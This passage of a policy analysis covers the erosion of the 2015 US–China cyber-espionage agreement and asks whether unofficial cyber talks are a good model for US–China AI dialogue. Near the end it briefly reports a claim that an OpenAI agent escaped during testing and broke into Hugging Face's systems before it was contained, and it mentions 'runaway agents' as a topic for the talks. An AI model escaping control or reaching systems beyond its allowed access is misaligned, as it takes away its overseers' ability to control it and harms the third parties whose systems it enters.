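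In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with working for a hacking group known as APT10. They allegedly broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. Prosecutors tied them to the MSS bureau in Tianjin and said the group's campaign ran from about 2006 to 2018, according to the department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged*. This time the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, explicitly said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged activity violated China's 2015 commitment.

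Rosenstein inferred the commercial motive partly from the choice of victims, many of them in industries that the Chinese government's Made in China 2025 plan had listed for development. The same defendants were also accused of hacking NASA laboratories and the US Navy, which would be legitimate spying under Washington's own distinction. No court has tested the charges, as far as the public record shows.

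British Foreign Secretary Jeremy Hunt also said the hacking went against the commitments China had made to Britain in 2015 and through the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). Because Britain was not in a tariff war with China, its accusation is harder to dismiss as a trade tactic.

China rejected these accusations. Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies* reported that its Foreign Ministry called the December charges groundless and the prosecution "a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations". The government had already responded to the USTR's findings with its own tariffs and a 71-page White Paper that accused Washington of "trade bullyism".

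The denials followed an old pattern. In 2013 a Foreign Ministry spokesman had dismissed Mandiant's report as irresponsible and unprofessional, and after Snowden's disclosures the state-run *Global Times* accused the United States of hypocrisy. In December 2015, three months after the agreement, Xi returned to that theme in a speech at China's World Internet Conference, mentioning the theft of trade secrets together with "cyber surveillance" and criticising double standards. Segal thought Beijing might use the new norm against Washington, which openly defended some kinds of spying while China admitted to none.

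### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

More recent American complaints concern a different kind of hacking. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. According to MeriTalk, the assessment highlighted two campaigns. In Volt Typhoon, hackers gained access to critical infrastructure so that China could attack it in a crisis or war. In Salt Typhoon, hackers broke into American telecommunications networks.

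Neither campaign clearly breaks the 2015 agreement, which bans only theft for the benefit of companies. Hackers can prepare to disable a water system without stealing trade secrets. Telecommunications companies are commercial victims, but access to their networks is valuable to an intelligence service, and the agreement does not cover that kind of spying.

Obama and Xi had also welcomed a 2015 report by the United Nations expert group, which said that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That norm comes closer to covering the Volt Typhoon intrusions, but gaining access for later use does not in itself cause damage.

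The 2026 assessment still ranks China as the most active and persistent threat to American infrastructure networks, according to WaterISAC (*The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Highlights an Increasingly Complex* security environment). Gabbard told senators that foreign hackers, including China's, would keep trying to collect intelligence and "create options for future disruption" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). A critic in The National Interest (2026) complained that the assessment was noncommittal about specific operations now under way. These rankings cover hostile activity of every kind, so they are poor evidence of whether commercial espionage has risen or fallen since 2018.

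### Why the agreement eroded

The agreement's wording was part of the problem. Obama and Xi never explained how to tell whether hackers intended to help companies or protect national security, and Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may have counted the theft of dual-use technology as protecting national security. FireEye found that investigators often could not tell without knowing who eventually used the data. The Trump administration then blurred the line further when it began to treat economic security as part of national security. Burke thinks this gave people in China more justification for commercial hacking.

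The promise not to "knowingly support" theft left another gap. Segal had warned in 2016 that hacking might move to criminal gangs or other proxies. The two men charged in December 2018 worked for a company in Tianjin and, according to prosecutors, acted in association with the MSS. But loose wording cannot explain all of the hacking, since APT10's alleged victims included banks and packaging and mining companies, and it is hard to see how China could justify all of those break-ins on national security grounds.

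The shift from the PLA to the MSS explains who did the hacking in 2018 better than why it increased. MSS groups already accounted for most of the intrusions that CrowdStrike saw in late 2015, but FireEye's total still fell to fewer than five by May 2016. The MSS had therefore either held back for a time or hidden its work better. APT10, at least, is more likely to have hidden its work, since it was charged with operating from 2006 to 2018. Burke reports the view that China never meant to comply for long.

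Xi may have regarded the agreement as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said in September 2018 that Chinese hacking had been growing for about a year and a half, which fits that timing. But China had made the same promise to Britain and the G20, and Obama's departure did not affect those commitments. Chinese participants at the January 2017 session also asked Segal several times whether the new administration would continue the official talks, which suggests they did not consider the arrangement over.

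The same timing suggests that the trade war was not the original cause. Hacking was apparently rising by early 2017, months before the USTR opened its investigation and more than a year before the first tariffs. The trade war may have worsened the hacking later, since China had less to gain from restraint once tariffs were in place. Painter had expected China to keep the agreement even if the trade conflict intensified, because it had made similar commitments to other countries.

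The evidence best fits the view that the agreement was a narrow promise, which the PLA was already beginning to keep for other reasons and the MSS had the means and room to evade. The lack of verification made evasion less risky, because Washington had to rely on what victims and security companies happened to detect. Washington took more than three years to formally tie a specific hacking campaign to a breach. It also let the pressure ease, and as late as July 2018 it had not publicly used any of the tools tied to the agreement, such as a formal notice of violation or the sanctions it had threatened in 2015.

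## Whether the dialogue is a good model for US–China talks on AI

The CSIS–CICIR dialogue is a fairly good model for AI talks that aim to exchange information, but a weak one for talks that aim to limit what either country builds. Official AI talks have so far aimed mostly to exchange information, although the presidents have agreed on broad principles about human control of weapons.

### Official talks since 2024

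Joe Biden and Xi agreed in late 2023 to begin official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the risks and global governance of AI, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). That November the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

It is unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the nuclear understanding. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, credits the meeting with producing it (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*), but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress". As with the 2015 agreement, a deal followed talks, but little public evidence connects the two.

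The delegations also wanted different things from Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see the AI talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If Harold and colleagues are right, China joined the cyber talks in 2009 for a similar reason, to ease American irritation.

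The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. In May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, he and Xi agreed to restart official talks. The first session took place that September, within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng there, said he wanted protocols on non-state actors and on runaway agents, meaning autonomous AI systems that have escaped control (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

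It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the round as planned for that month.

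Bessent said the presidents had agreed at their own meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump told NBC that they had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

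The incident channel is similarly vague. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was already operating. In mid-November EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### Unofficial talks on AI

Experts kept meeting during the two years when officials did not. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began Track 2 talks on AI and national security in 2019. They met in neutral countries with funding from two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. David Edelman, who has taken part in the talks for seven years, said in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) that anxiety about AI seemed to unite the two countries more than any other set of issues.

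Other groups have also set up talks. Around the time of the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held a more detailed exchange in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. With so many overlapping groups, it will be hard to tell later which ones influenced an agreement, as it was with the cyber talks before 2015.

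People who argue for AI talks tend to cite precedents other than the CSIS–CICIR dialogue. Siddiqui and colleagues cite American and Soviet work on nuclear safety, and Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, has spoken of a "red telephone" like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now researches AI governance, cited the 2015 agreement as a warning in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Because the CSIS–CICIR dialogue has few prominent advocates, the case for copying it has to come mainly from its record.

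### What AI talks could copy

The two governments use different names for the subject. At the end of Xi's visit in September 2026, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing announced an AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. A few days later, Trump ordered American agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

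Other differences in vocabulary matter more. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such words can mean protecting a country's own technology from foreigners as well as protecting users. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, says that before the two sides can report incidents to each other, they have to agree on what counts as a major risk and when a model is seriously out of control.

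Unofficial talks suit this work, and the cyber dialogue shows roughly what they can achieve. By 2015 the Chinese participants understood the American distinction between commercial espionage and other spying, though they would not endorse it. After eight years the two sides still disagreed about whether "security" covers political content. Similar talks on AI could at least show officials that the two sides mean different things by the same word before they put it in an agreement.

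A second reason to copy the dialogue is that it continued when official talks failed. CSIS and CICIR met in February 2015, nine months after China had left the Cyber Working Group. Official AI talks could break down in the same way. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The new AI talks began inside trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop them too. However, the CSIS–CICIR dialogue had also paused for 21 months, so it was not fully protected from politics. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have run more continuously.

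The scenario exercises may be the easiest part to reuse. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, and warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. CSIS and CICIR tried two exercises in 2011, and Lewis thought the one where each side knew the other was attacking went worse. AI talks could start with a scenario about a runaway AI agent that neither government controls, so participants could practise sharing information without first accusing each other.

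Serving officials could also learn things in unofficial talks that they need for the official ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries, the people who know how to evaluate advanced AI models are often not the people with authority. No single American institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or the diplomacy. Track 1.5 talks bring the experts and officials together, and some of the officials may later negotiate. Kimmel similarly recommends that governments draw on outside expertise and get closer to the margins of the unofficial AI talks.

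In an essay of 13 May 2026, summarised by AI Safety in China, CICIR warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other security problems. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly AI was advancing. This interest is a more promising start than the cyber talks had, because the Chinese participants there would not discuss whether commercial espionage was legitimate.

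But CICIR's main advantage as a partner, its ties to the MSS, may matter less on AI. In the cyber talks, those ties connected it to people whose behaviour Washington wanted to change. Chinese AI policy involves several other bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries responsible for industry and science. An American institute that copied the 2009 arrangement and met only CICIR could fail to reach many of the officials who shape that policy.

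### Kimmel's warning and his poll

Kimmel calls the 2015 agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", and its record supports that description. Kimmel's reason is that the agreement depended on the hackers' intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

The criticism is mainly an argument against signing a similar agreement on AI, and applies less to unofficial talks, which Kimmel supports. Another of Kimmel's examples is more relevant to the new incident channel. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart through a crisis hotline, and the PLA did not connect the call.

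To find out which AI topics might be workable despite such problems, Kimmel polled seven former American officials and six experts. The officials had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the experts were involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on how likely official talks were to make meaningful progress and on how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

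Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it was feasible. The former officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

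When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

With thirteen respondents, one or two people could have changed the ranking. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the unofficial experts through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a representative sample. The gap between them is still believable, because the former officials had seen talks with China fail for reasons unrelated to the topic, while the unofficial experts deal mostly with people who have chosen to discuss AI safety. The unofficial experts may overestimate what governments will accept, and the former officials may rely too much on lessons from other subjects. Putting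 both groups in the same meetings, as Track 1.5 does, would let them test each other's assumptions before formal talks.

### Where AI differs from commercial hacking

The usefulness of the cyber precedent depends on what the AI talks are for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the talks could set up a way to manage crises, with red lines around issues such as AI-enabled hacking and biosecurity. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that both proposals are too ambitious for the next phase, and that officials should not treat the talks as an arms control negotiation.

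If Brookings is right, the CSIS–CICIR dialogue is a better model than its critics might think, because it worked best for explaining positions. On McGuire's view, the precedent is discouraging, since American pressure seems to explain the 2015 agreement better than the talks do.

The incident channel falls between these aims. Reporting an accident is an exchange of information, but each government would have to promise to do it even when the facts are embarrassing. Yuyuan Tantian wants rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report them. The hotline that followed the 2015 agreement is a limited precedent, because police could use it against criminals whom neither government wanted to protect. A government might not report an accident involving its own secret military system.

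Many AI dangers threaten both countries. For example, neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make biological weapons, whoever built the model. In the cyber dispute, by contrast, the Americans wanted China to stop doing something that benefited Chinese companies. Both sides therefore have a reason to cooperate on AI without threats, which helps explain why three of the four leading topics in Kimmel's poll concern weapons and non-state actors.

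The two sides may still disagree about the remedy. Bessent said in May 2026 that the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors. That could seriously affect Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest models for anyone to download. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in AI Safety in China, supports cooperation on cyberattacks and runaway systems but warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models. She also says China would not accept risk rules that the United States had defined alone. Talks about a shared danger could therefore return to the old dispute, in which Washington asks China to give something up.

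Compliance would also be hard to check. Hackers who break into a company's network leave traces there, so firms such as FireEye could count intrusions even when they could not establish the motive. But outsiders may see nothing when a company skips a safety test or an army lets software choose a target. They can test a published model, but not one kept inside a company or a defence ministry. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has this weakness, because a human who approves every recommendation without thinking would still count as "involved" under a loose reading.

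Washington also has less obvious leverage than it had in 2015. The sanctions threat that year was new, tied to a specific demand, and timed for a state visit that Xi wanted to go well. The nearest equivalent on AI is control over advanced chips, but the United States already uses that to compete with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to these chips. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own supply. An offer to relax the controls might still interest Beijing, but it would conflict with the American aim of staying ahead in AI. Trump has also said he opposes strong regulation of AI, so it isn't clear what restraint he would ask China to match.

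Companies are more important to AI talks than they were to the cyber dialogue, where they were mainly the victims. Developers now hold much of the knowledge that governments need. Tsinghua CISS describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, before an open-source Chinese model helped contain it. Governments cannot warn each other about an incident like this until the developer tells them. CSIS's description of the 2011 delegations mentions technical experts but no companies, so AI talks would need to add them. China-US Focus argues for including company experts, who can advise on technical safeguards as well as governance.

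The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records an example to follow, an eighth round of talks that included people from industry. The organisers published the names of both delegations, which CSIS and CICIR did not do for their 2011 session. Publishing names makes it easier to tell whether participants went on to negotiate for their governments.

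Company experts could also reveal too much. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that some safety techniques also make AI systems more useful, so explaining them could strengthen a rival. Participants might also disclose how advanced their country's systems are. Guest and Williams suggest safer subjects, such as lessons from testing models before release, national regulation and possible red lines. CSIS and CICIR dealt with a similar problem by discussing policy and saying little about specific capabilities, but doing the same in AI talks would leave out some of the technical detail that makes company experts worth inviting.

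### The nuclear talks that began in 2004

American and Chinese specialists held Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons before CSIS and CICIR began theirs on hacking. The nuclear talks ran from 2004 to 2019, and Pacific Forum organised them on the American side. In a 2020 review, Pacific Forum judged that the talks had improved each side's understanding of the other's nuclear thinking but had not led to the sustained official dialogue that Washington wanted. The second finding is more persuasive because organisers have reason to praise their own work.

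The nuclear case suggests that even fifteen years of unofficial talks may not persuade a government to begin official ones if it expects to lose from them. Kimmel argues that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating while it is behind, and considers this a stronger parallel to AI than arms control agreements are. Chinese participants in the cyber dialogue similarly said in 2012 that openness is hard for the weaker side. If Beijing believes it is behind in AI, it may welcome talks about accidents and terrorists but refuse to reveal or limit its most capable systems.
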